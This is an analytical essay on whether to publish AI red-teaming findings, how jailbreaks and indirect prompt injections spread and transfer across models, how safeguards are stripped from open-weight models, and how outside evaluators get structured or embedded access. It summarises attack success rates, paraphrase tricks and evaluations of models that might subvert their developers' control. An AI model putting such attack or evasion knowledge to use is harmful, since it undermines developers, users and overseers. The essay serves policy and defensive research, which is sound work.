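### From discovery to repair

Most of the effort in an attack goes into finding one that works. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models with hidden instructions. An attempt counted as a success only if the model did something harmful and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Contestants succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Google's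 Gemini 2.5 Pro. A few skilled people accounted for a large share of the successes. Contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, so a real attacker would probably need more attempts.

Publication saves attackers much of the effort of developing an attack, depending on what the researchers publish. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that an insight mainly helps people who could almost have found it themselves, while ready-made code also helps people with little skill.

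Copying a shared attack takes almost no effort. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreaks that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and elsewhere between December 2022 and December 2023. About 79% of the 803 accounts that shared them posted only one, but 28 accounts kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. One of the most effective jailbreaks had been online for over 240 days. On one website, users voted for the jailbreaks that worked, so newcomers did not have to test them. The study covers sharing among users and does not show how attacks travelled from research papers to users.

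Adapting a published attack used to require an engineer. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to turn 30 published attacks into working code, in an average of 28 minutes each. For eight of the attacks, the agents worked from the paper's text alone. Leaving the code out of a paper therefore offers less protection than it did in 2020.

Repair makes attacks harder again. Retraining a leading model is slow, and *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) says that its safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. A separate filter is easier to update. On data from 2023, the share of jailbreaks that a fixed filter missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months. In a test that allowed fewer false alarms, weekly retraining cut the share from 4% to 0.3%. These results assume that attackers don't try to evade the filter, and this kind of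 retraining fails against completely new attacks. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that patches new jailbreaks every 24 hours.

Repairs to ordinary software take much longer. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI's role in finding software flaws, examined 1,417 security advisories and found that the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. For Google's Chrome browser, the 2026 figure was 36 to 45 days. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found that flaws in software that connects models to outside tools took an average of 37.3 days to fix, and that those still unfixed had been public for an average of 92.3 days. These figures don't measure how quickly a developer can fix a weakness in the model itself.

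### One attack, many models

The maker of a program can usually fix a flaw for all its users, but an attack on one company's model often works on other companies' models too. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models in the competition. Of the 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the others. Of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable, 0% worked on Opus 4.5. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which analyses an earlier competition, also found high transfer and warns that many systems could fail together.

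The 2026 figures may overstate transfer because contestants could take an attack that had worked on one model and adapt it to another. Newer models may also be more resistant. The attacks worked 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro and 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the comparison favours the newer model because contestants had found some of the attacks while targeting the older one.

An attack that works on the most resistant model is therefore the most useful for attacking other models, and also the one a developer most wants its red-teamers to find. The developer may fix its own model quickly while its competitors' models stay exposed. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which proposes a system for reporting AI flaws, notes that coordinating several companies is particularly difficult.

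### Repairs that fail and weights that nobody can patch

Retraining a model makes it resist particular attacks, but variations may still work, whereas a software patch normally removes the flaw. Shen and colleagues found that after OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreaks they tested worked less than 10% of the time. When they changed 10% of the words in the most effective ones, the success rate rose from 48% to 86%.

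That model is long out of date, but prompt injection has a deeper cause. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang explain in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) that many applications give a model its instructions and outside material as one piece of text, with no reliable boundary between them. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the problem is unlikely ever to be fully solved. In the competition, successes continued at a roughly constant rate, with no sign that contestants were running out of weaknesses to find. Dziemian and colleagues recommend limiting what an agent can do, as well as training it to resist attacks.

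After releasing a model's weights, a developer can publish a better version but can't change the copies people already have. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models with their safeguards removed that were published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. People repackaged each one 2.4 times on average, often to run on ordinary computers. The copies are on separate accounts and sites, so deleting the original doesn't remove them.

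Before November 2025, removing safeguards required some knowledge of how models work internally. A public tool then reduced the job to a single command, and the number of new models without safeguards rose from about 89 a month to about 338. Of 1,643 applications that used or recommended such models, 10a Labs classed 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as usable for both legitimate and harmful purposes.

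### Has publication caused misuse?

There is no good evidence that publishing red-teaming results has caused serious misuse. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) describes a handful of cases in which attackers pasted public jailbreaks into Gemini, all without success. Later that year, the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that an attacker linked to China got help from Gemini by giving a false, innocent reason for the request, a tactic people can think of without reading a research paper.

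In April 2026, Google published the results of searching an archive of 2 to 3 billion web pages a month for prompt injections. Malicious ones increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but most were simple. Attackers did not yet seem to be making large-scale use of the methods researchers had published in 2025. The search excluded most social media and started from familiar phrases, so it could have missed more original attacks. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

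Khodayari and colleagues analysed 1.2 billion web addresses, along with results from two other search services, and confirmed about 15,400 prompt injections. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of them. This is weak evidence of widespread copying, because several of the most common templates appeared on only one or two sites and the search relied on known phrases. Many of the injections were defensive, such as attempts by site owners to stop AI tools from using their content. When the team tested 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8%.

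The removal of safeguards from open-weight models is the clearest example of published research becoming a widely used tool. One of the main techniques draws on research into how models represent refusal internally, and its use grew sharply after someone packaged it as a tool. But people were already removing safeguards by retraining models, and 10a Labs counted models and applications, not victims. To show that publication caused harm, researchers would need to know what attackers would have done without it and to observe the misuse, which is difficult when an attacker runs a model privately.

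### When publication helps defenders more

Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Each side gains little if it would have had the knowledge anyway or can't use it. Attackers gain most when they are skilled enough to use a finding but not to discover it themselves, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". The benefit to defenders also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it.

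Some researchers reject the common argument that publishing does no harm because another team will soon publish the same thing. They say a team deciding whether to publish should instead ask what decision it would want the whole field to make.

Ordinary software flaws do well on this test because attackers can often find them independently, and a patch can reach most users automatically. Flaws in locks do badly because they are harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system.

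Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security more often than publishing software flaws does. They were thinking mainly of uses such as fake voices, which exploit people's trust in each other. A jailbreak exploits a flaw in the model itself, so the comparison with software works better when one company controls the model.

| Question | Flaw in one company's hosted model | Flaw shared by open-weight models |
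|---|---|---|
| Can attackers use it? | Yes, but the company can detect them and close their accounts | Yes, on their own machines, where the developer can't see them |
| Does a fix exist? | Often a new filter, with retraining later | Only in a new version, or in outside filters that an attacker can leave off |
| Can the fix reach everyone? | Yes, through the company's servers | No, because old copies remain |

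**A flaw one company can fix.** Publishing an attack before the company has fixed it can sometimes reduce misuse. Suppose attackers already use it a times a day, and publication adds b uses a day but shortens the repair time from T₀ days to T₁. Publication reduces total misuse if

(a + b) × T₁ < a × T₀

Suppose attackers who already know about a flaw use it 20 times a day, publication adds 50 uses a day, and the repair takes 10 days with publication and 100 days without. Attackers then use the flaw 700 times before it is repaired if it is published, and 2,000 times if it is not. Publication stops helping if the repair that follows takes longer than about 28 days. If no attacker knows about the flaw, early publication can only add misuse. A private warning that gets the same ten-day repair leads to only 200 uses, which is the basic argument for telling the company first.

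Google's response to the attacker who gave a false excuse fits this case well. Google disabled the attacker's accounts, strengthened its filters and the model, and described the method publicly.

Publishing an attack can lead to more uses of it than it prevents if the attack also works on other companies' models. If a competitor's model stays unfixed for 100 days, publication could add 50 uses a day there, or 5,000 in total, far more than the 1,300 it prevented at the first company. Researchers therefore need to test an attack on other models before they treat it as one company's problem.

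**When open-weight models share a flaw**, publishing it can't shorten the repair time for existing copies, so the extra misuse continues for as long as people use them. Publication can still help developers try to avoid the flaw in their next model and help companies that run the current one add filters. But *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes technical protections for open-weight models as immature. A general description of the flaw may also be enough for much of this defensive work. Shevlane and Dafoe's account therefore supports publishing the finding but holding back an easy-to-use tool. The jump from 89 to 338 models a month suggests that holding back a tool can matter even when the method is already public.

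### What secrecy would cost

Without published details, outsiders can't check whether a safeguard works. Dziemian and colleagues point to defences that reportedly stopped every attack in testing but that newer attacks easily bypassed. A customer who relied on the original results would have had a false sense of security.

Publicity also presses companies to act. FLARE-AI cites studies from other industries in which disclosure by outsiders improved security and made repairs much faster. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found that AI companies' disclosure policies began to cover AI flaws only after researchers had described them and incidents had occurred, although the delay was shorter for jailbreaks and prompt injection. Shen and colleagues privately informed five organisations of their findings and reported that only one had replied to acknowledge them by the time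 they submitted their paper.

The argument that attackers already know about an attack is convincing for simple jailbreaks that hundreds of hobbyists are sharing, but weaker for an attack that took an expert hundreds of attempts to find. Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against considering only the most capable attackers, such as governments, because less capable ones depend more on what others publish.

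Researchers can get many of the benefits of openness without publishing every attack. Dziemian and colleagues released their test environment so others could try their own attacks, but described the most widely effective templates only in general terms. They gave each company the attacks on its models and shared the full set with the British and American government testers. They also published 95 attacks on Qwen that had not worked on any closed model. This protected the closed models but left copies of Qwen already in use exposed.

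## Structured access through a controlled interface

Structured access means using a model through an interface that permits some operations and blocks others. A developer can use it to let outsiders work on a model without handing the model over, much as researchers can share a test environment without sharing their attacks.

### From GPT-3 to research interfaces

Shevlane (2022) points out in *Structured Access* that a model's weights are both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which people can use. A developer that shares the weights gives away both. If the weights stay on the developer's servers, outsiders can use the model without learning enough to rebuild it. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was an early example. Approved customers used it through an interface, and OpenAI allowed some uses, banned others such as spam, and judged the rest case by case.

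Shevlane distinguishes use controls, which govern who may use a model and for what, from modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from getting around those rules by altering the model or building a copy.

Withholding part of a model is a poor substitute for a controlled interface. Microsoft researchers who worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT published the model but withheld the code needed to produce text. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a replacement online had full use of it. An interface also lets the developer withdraw a permission that turns out to be dangerous.

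Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, asked what is the least access an outside researcher needs. They examined 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. Only six papers relied entirely on an interface, while 32 used models that the researchers or their organisation had built and 22 used models that anyone could download. The sample leans towards company research because it began with the publications of five AI organisations. But seven academics among the interviewees said that access had strongly influenced which projects they took on.

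Bucknall and Trager proposed a "research API", an interface with more functions than customers get. It would offer token scores, fine-tuning, families of related models to compare, continued access to old versions, and information about how the developer built the model. More trusted researchers would get more sensitive permissions, much like the special researcher logins that GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* had already suggested. Bucknall and Trager left out activations and weights, which they considered too sensitive while the methods that use them were immature.

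### What developers offer outside testers

By default, OpenAI gives outside testers models meant for public release. When a test needs more access, OpenAI may provide early versions, models with fewer safeguards, direct access to a model's written reasoning, and some of the company's own results. For GPT-5, testers in biology and cybersecurity tried the model with and without its safeguards. OpenAI offers to pay its testers, and the payment never depends on the result. Its 2025 account of these arrangements sets no minimum testing time.

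Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as current evaluators, and METR's team now has access similar to an employee's. Earlier evaluators had much less access. According to Charnock and colleagues, external evaluators had one week each for Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, whereas the EU Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Both models date from 2025, so evaluators may now get a different amount of time.

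Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot exercise that METR began in February 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March, about as long as the EU Code suggests, but METR may not have been able to test every model throughout that period.

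Access to unreleased models and their reasoning is a real improvement on what customers get. It is still much more limited than the research API, since OpenAI's list includes neither token scores nor fine-tuning.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a closed model internally distinguishes test prompts from real ones. It plans to train a probe on the model's activations, using 2,000 prompts. A well-designed interface might handle the request like this:

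1. The evaluator logs in with a password and a hardware key. The developer has already vetted the organisation and set a date on which the account expires.
2. The interface compares the request with the account's permissions. This account may train a probe on one layer of the model but may not download activations.
3. The developer's machines run the prompts and train the probe. If each prompt has 100 tokens and the layer produces 8,000 numbers per token, the run generates 2,000 × 100 × 8,000 = 1.6 billion numbers, and all of them stay on the developer's servers.
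4. A filter checks the output and returns a single figure, the share of new prompts that the probe sorted correctly.
5. The system logs who asked for what and when. Reviewers then look for suspicious patterns across many requests.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) recommend most of these controls in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a Google-funded report for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Ordinary cybersecurity already uses nearly all of them.

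The fourth step is the hardest to get right. If evaluators supply their own code, it could return part of the model disguised as an accuracy score. The developer can inspect every program, which takes skilled staff and time, or allow only operations it has written itself, which limits evaluators to tests the developer foresaw.

### What each permission allows and reveals

| Permission | A check it makes possible | What it may leak | A limit that reduces the leak |
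|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Whether the product gives harmful answers | Answers that someone could use to train an imitation | A cap on queries, and a contract that bans such training |
| Sampling without safeguards | Whether a refusal was hiding a dangerous ability | Dangerous answers, or the model's help to a thief who steals the login | Vetted staff, hardware keys and accounts that expire |
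| Token probabilities | Whether a changed prompt makes a harmful answer more likely, even if the model still refuses | The model's width | Values for only the few tokens the test needs |
| Activations | Whether a probe can detect signs of deception | Design details and, with enough data, approximate weights | Running the probe on the developer's machines and returning only its score |
| Gradients | Whether the model has a hidden trigger | Internal parameters | Returning a summary, such as which words mattered most |
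| Fine-tuning | Whether a little training restores an ability that safety training suppressed | A working method for removing safeguards | Approving each training job and keeping the retrained copy in a sandbox |

The permissions run roughly from shallow to deep, but shallow access can still be dangerous. Hurel and colleagues rate ordinary querying as a high risk for jailbreaks and a medium risk for model theft. They consider changing a model's internals the riskiest form of access, partly because someone could plant a hidden behaviour. These ratings are based on expert judgement rather than counts of incidents.

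Fine-tuning through an interface avoids part of that danger. The evaluator retrains a separate copy, so customers never use the altered model. A developer can also allow fine-tuning without letting the evaluator see any activations.

### Remote interpretability tools

The National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded American research service, shows that remote access to a model's internals can work. It runs large open-weight models on shared computers. A researcher writes a short program that specifies which internal values to read or change, sends it to the service, and gets back the values the program saved. This lets people study models that are too large for their own machines.

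The service does not need to hide the models' internals, because anyone can download the weights. A developer using this design for a closed model would need to restrict what a program can return, inspect programs for attempts to smuggle out data, and decide how much of the model's layout to reveal.

In Shevlane's simplest proposal, the evaluator uploads an automated interpretability tool, and the developer runs it and sends back the results. But writing such a tool is hard when the evaluator cannot see the model. Bucknall and Trager describe a solution from OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds tools for analysing private data. The evaluator would write and debug the code on a mock version of the system, and the developer would then run it on the real one.

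Many checks don't require the evaluator to see raw values. An evaluator can switch off part of a model and observe how its answers change without knowing what that part was computing. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes a related test in which the evaluator adds a pattern to the model's activations that should make the model more cautious, then measures how much its answers change.

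Bucknall and Trager's interviewees disagreed about how much a developer could keep hidden this way. One thought researchers could map where a model handles a piece of information without seeing the numbers. Another thought any useful tool would reveal how many components the model has and how large they are. The second view is probably right for exploratory work, where a researcher doesn't yet know which component matters. A fixed check, such as the probe in the example, can reveal much less.

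In 2023, one interviewee said that interpretability still needed full access to a model's code and could not yet be done through an interface. The American service has since weakened that objection. No one has yet tested whether the same tools are still useful once the developer of a closed model has restricted their output.

### Leaks that build up over many queries

An interface can leak information about a model even when it approves every request correctly. Carlini and colleagues showed that someone can find a model's width by collecting more full lists of token scores than the width. Suppose the width is 4,096 and each evaluator may collect 1,000 lists. One evaluator can learn only that the width is at least 1,000, but five who pool their lists have 5,000, which is enough to find it.

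Limiting what each list contains works better here than limiting how many lists evaluators can collect. If the interface only ever returns scores for the same ten tokens, the lists can vary in at most ten independent ways, however many the evaluators collect. Ten tokens are enough for a multiple-choice test but too few for studying open-ended answers. The developer also has to fix the ten tokens in advance, because an evaluator who could pick new ones each time could repeat a prompt and piece together the full list.

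The developer can't limit ordinary answers this way, because the evaluator needs to read them. Hurel and colleagues recommend reviewing the pattern of queries for signs that someone is copying the model. This will produce false alarms, since a large capability test also sends thousands of automated questions on a narrow subject. The developer can reduce the false alarms by asking for a test plan in advance, but then it learns even more about the test.

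### The developer can see the test

Evaluators who work through an interface send their questions to the developer they are checking, which could train its next model on them. The developer logs these queries to protect the model from theft, so it keeps a copy of the test. If an evaluator uploads an interpretability tool, the developer gets that too.

OpenAI's offer not to store some testers' inputs and outputs addresses this, but an outside tester cannot easily confirm that nothing was kept. The offer also conflicts with the session logs that Hurel and colleagues recommend as a defence against theft. One compromise would be to record the type and number of operations but not their content. Reviewers could then notice an unusual volume of requests for token scores, but they would miss a dangerous question.

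A neutral organisation could hold the full logs instead. Bucknall and Trager suggest an independent body between developers and researchers that would enforce privacy for both, though they don't discuss logs specifically. But keeping several companies' secrets and several evaluators' tests in one place would make such a body an attractive target.

### Is it the model that customers will get?

The evaluator sees only what the interface returns and has to trust the developer about which model produced it. Confusion is common even without deception. Bucknall and Trager cite a researcher who explained a model's odd behaviour by assuming that the developer had trained it on human feedback. After publication, the researcher learned that the model had not been trained that way, which invalidated the explanation.

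Timing causes a similar problem. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change considerably during the 20 business days before release, so a longer test may examine a version that customers never use. Testing only the final version would avoid this but leave less time. A sensible compromise is to run the long tests on an early version, keep that version available, and repeat the most important tests on the final model.

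None of this would stop a developer that wanted to deceive evaluators. It could send their requests to a safer model, and evaluators who compared the answers with the released product's might attribute any difference to settings or filters. Ruling out a substitution requires proof of which model ran, which an ordinary interface doesn't provide.

### Who decides what the interface allows

Shevlane acknowledges that structured access concentrates power in developers, who decide who can do what and may have a commercial interest in those decisions. This conflict of interest is worse for safety checks, because a developer can withhold the permission needed to find a flaw in its own model. Employees don't face the same restrictions. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post, argues that closing this gap between employees and outsiders should be a priority, partly so that outsiders can use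 the best models for safety work.

Shevlane proposes taking some of these decisions away from the developer. Governments could require a minimum level of access for outside researchers, or a central body could host many companies' models and apply the same rules to all of them. Bucknall and Trager suggest a more modest step, in which a board independent of the company's own research weighs each request. The board could overrule a self-interested refusal, but it could approve only what the interface already supports. If the developer never built a way to request gradients, someone would still have to build one after the board approved the request.

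## Evaluators working inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works in the developer's offices and on its systems. Evaluators limited to an interface see only what the developer built it to return, while embedded evaluators can also read internal documents, watch a model change during training and ask staff questions that nobody planned for.

### Fewer copies, better-informed outsiders

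Evaluators who work on site and do everything on the developer's machines have no database of their own to protect, so thieves have one fewer organisation to attack. In May 2026, a bug left one such database, at METR, reachable from outside.

But the evaluators learn much more, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that they have to. Outsiders who tested only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because it happened much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally. Many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every place the model runs. An outsider who can judge all this knows a great deal about how the company builds its models, which competitors would also like to know.

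Evaluators remember what they learned inside a company even after they return its laptop, so the company tries to control whom it lets in, whom they talk to, what they publish and where they work next. The hardest case is evaluators who serve rival companies, such as METR, which has agreed to work with both Anthropic and OpenAI. The proposed ban on working at two AI companies at once would make leaks to competitors less likely, but it would also stop an evaluator from comparing two companies' safeguards firsthand.

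### The agreements of autumn 2026

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes a September promise by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access", much as regulators' supervisors sometimes work inside banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise the same month, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Both companies also made a more modest commitment under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Anthropic summarises it, companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, without specifying how much those evaluators may see.

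Anthropic announced in October that it had started hosting evaluators inside the company, beginning with six people from METR. It gave them company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). The team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

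On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the projects. Apollo Research and Transluce also published their own terms, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* respectively.

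| Evaluator and company | Team and time | Question | What the evaluator can see | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, under a promise of ongoing access | How risky Anthropic's models and practices are | Internal tools and systems, much like Anthropic's own risk team | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, including unfinished versions, with training data, monitoring systems and some researchers | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
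| Goodfire at OpenAI | A group of interpretability researchers | What happens inside a model during training | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then the quality of its monitors | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Independent, but OpenAI can redact and can ask for a delay |
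| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | A handful of models with their unedited reasoning, selected tests and many old transcripts | Transluce controls the text, but can publish nothing about internal-only models |

OpenAI gives Transluce devices, computing power and a temporary workspace, and Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. OpenAI's protocols for all four organisations also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which normally restrict where someone may work next.

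Transluce has the clearest process for escalating disputes. It takes a disagreement about access or redactions first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that fails, it can also approach the committee directly. OpenAI decides whether to grant more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

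The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted report, which matters because Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. An internal-only model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, and if Transluce found a similar danger in another, it could warn the committee but not the public.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best test of these arrangements so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR wanted to know how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Some researchers worry that AI systems will eventually build their successors with little human help, and that progress will then become too fast to control.

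METR's assessment of Anthropic lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. Most of this took place before Anthropic announced the six-person arrangement, so the assessment is an imperfect guide to how that arrangement will work.

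METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and called this estimate substantially uncertain too.

The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. That could mean the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to such tests than its competitors do.

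Anthropic let METR freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material included an analysis of possible bottlenecks to further acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR therefore stated publicly that it saw no such bottleneck, but could not publish much of its evidence.

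For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. As written, that right is much broader than the "narrow" redactions Anthropic described in October. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

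### What a reader can infer

The public evidence that progress has sped up is stronger than the public evidence that its pace has doubled. Every figure in METR's range of alternative analyses is above 1, but the range is too wide to establish a factor of two. To conclude that progress is about twice as fast, a reader has to rely partly on METR's judgement of evidence that Anthropic removed.

Readers also learned that Anthropic's public report had obscured how close its estimate of AI's effect on its research was to a twofold speed-up. In August, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too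 low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was not false, but only someone with both versions could see how close it was to being false.

The companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows that METR will also disagree with Anthropic in public. METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In a harsher review in May, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and badly framed questions. These disagreements are good evidence that Anthropic does not dictate METR's verdicts.

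They are not evidence that the verdicts are right. Readers have to trust that Anthropic gave METR complete and accurate data, that the redactions were necessary, and that METR weighed the hidden evidence sensibly. The last requires the most trust, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. A second opinion is most useful when evidence is ambiguous, and the redactions prevent other experts from giving one. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the public one, which may be true, but nobody outside the two organisations can check it.

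How much an endorsement raises a reader's confidence depends on the evaluator's reputation. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. If an evaluator endorses such claims 80% of the time when they are true and 20% of the time when they are false, its endorsement raises the reader's confidence from 50% to 80%. If the figures are 60% and 40%, confidence rises only to 60%. A reader who has the evidence can judge how reliable the evaluator is, but one who doesn't has to guess from the evaluator's past work.

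Ajeya Cotra made this argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), six weeks before the assessment appeared. She works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She says that outsiders can tell a thorough evaluator from a friendly one only if evaluators publish their evidence and methods. She also questions whether "verification" is the right goal yet. Companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute, so she wants evaluators to produce new evidence, as scientists do, instead of only judging what companies say. She accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. In METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, for example, the investigators described their methods but did not publish their prompts or code.

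Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses how to ensure that evaluators' access produces useful results. METR's assessment illustrates the difference between access and evidence. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access, which greatly improved METR's knowledge, but the public received only a small part of the evidence. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, says expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes. Outsiders cannot repeat an assessment based on private interviews and data the company has redacted.

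### Apollo's limits and Altman's promise

OpenAI's pilots restrict what evaluators can learn as well as what they can publish. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else at the company contacts Apollo's team, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, NPR reports.

Apollo also can't publish something an employee said unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can report the lapse if it finds the gap in the logs. If it can't find the gap and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects the company from rumours, since employees can be wrong about events they heard of second-hand. But readers can learn very little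 from a refusal, because OpenAI might refuse whether the story was false or true and embarrassing.

Apollo considers the right to explain such limits essential to the deal, and calls it "meta-transparency". OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then tell readers how the removal affects their ability to judge the result. These terms resemble METR's at Anthropic, so Apollo's two reports could also leave out evidence behind their conclusions.

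Critics say none of this amounts to the access Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the projects were very narrow and that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argues that talking to staff helps evaluators discover what they have failed to ask about. Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, but he also concludes that the pilots do not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the promise.

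OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to the main safety claims.

The critics are right about the promise itself, since Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's explanation is a reasonable defence of starting small, because a company can widen access later but cannot make an outsider forget a secret, but it is a weaker defence of the restrictions on conversation. A list of approved contacts works well when evaluators already know what they are looking for. Apollo is looking for misbehaviour that OpenAI may have missed, and an employee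 who noticed it may not be on the list.

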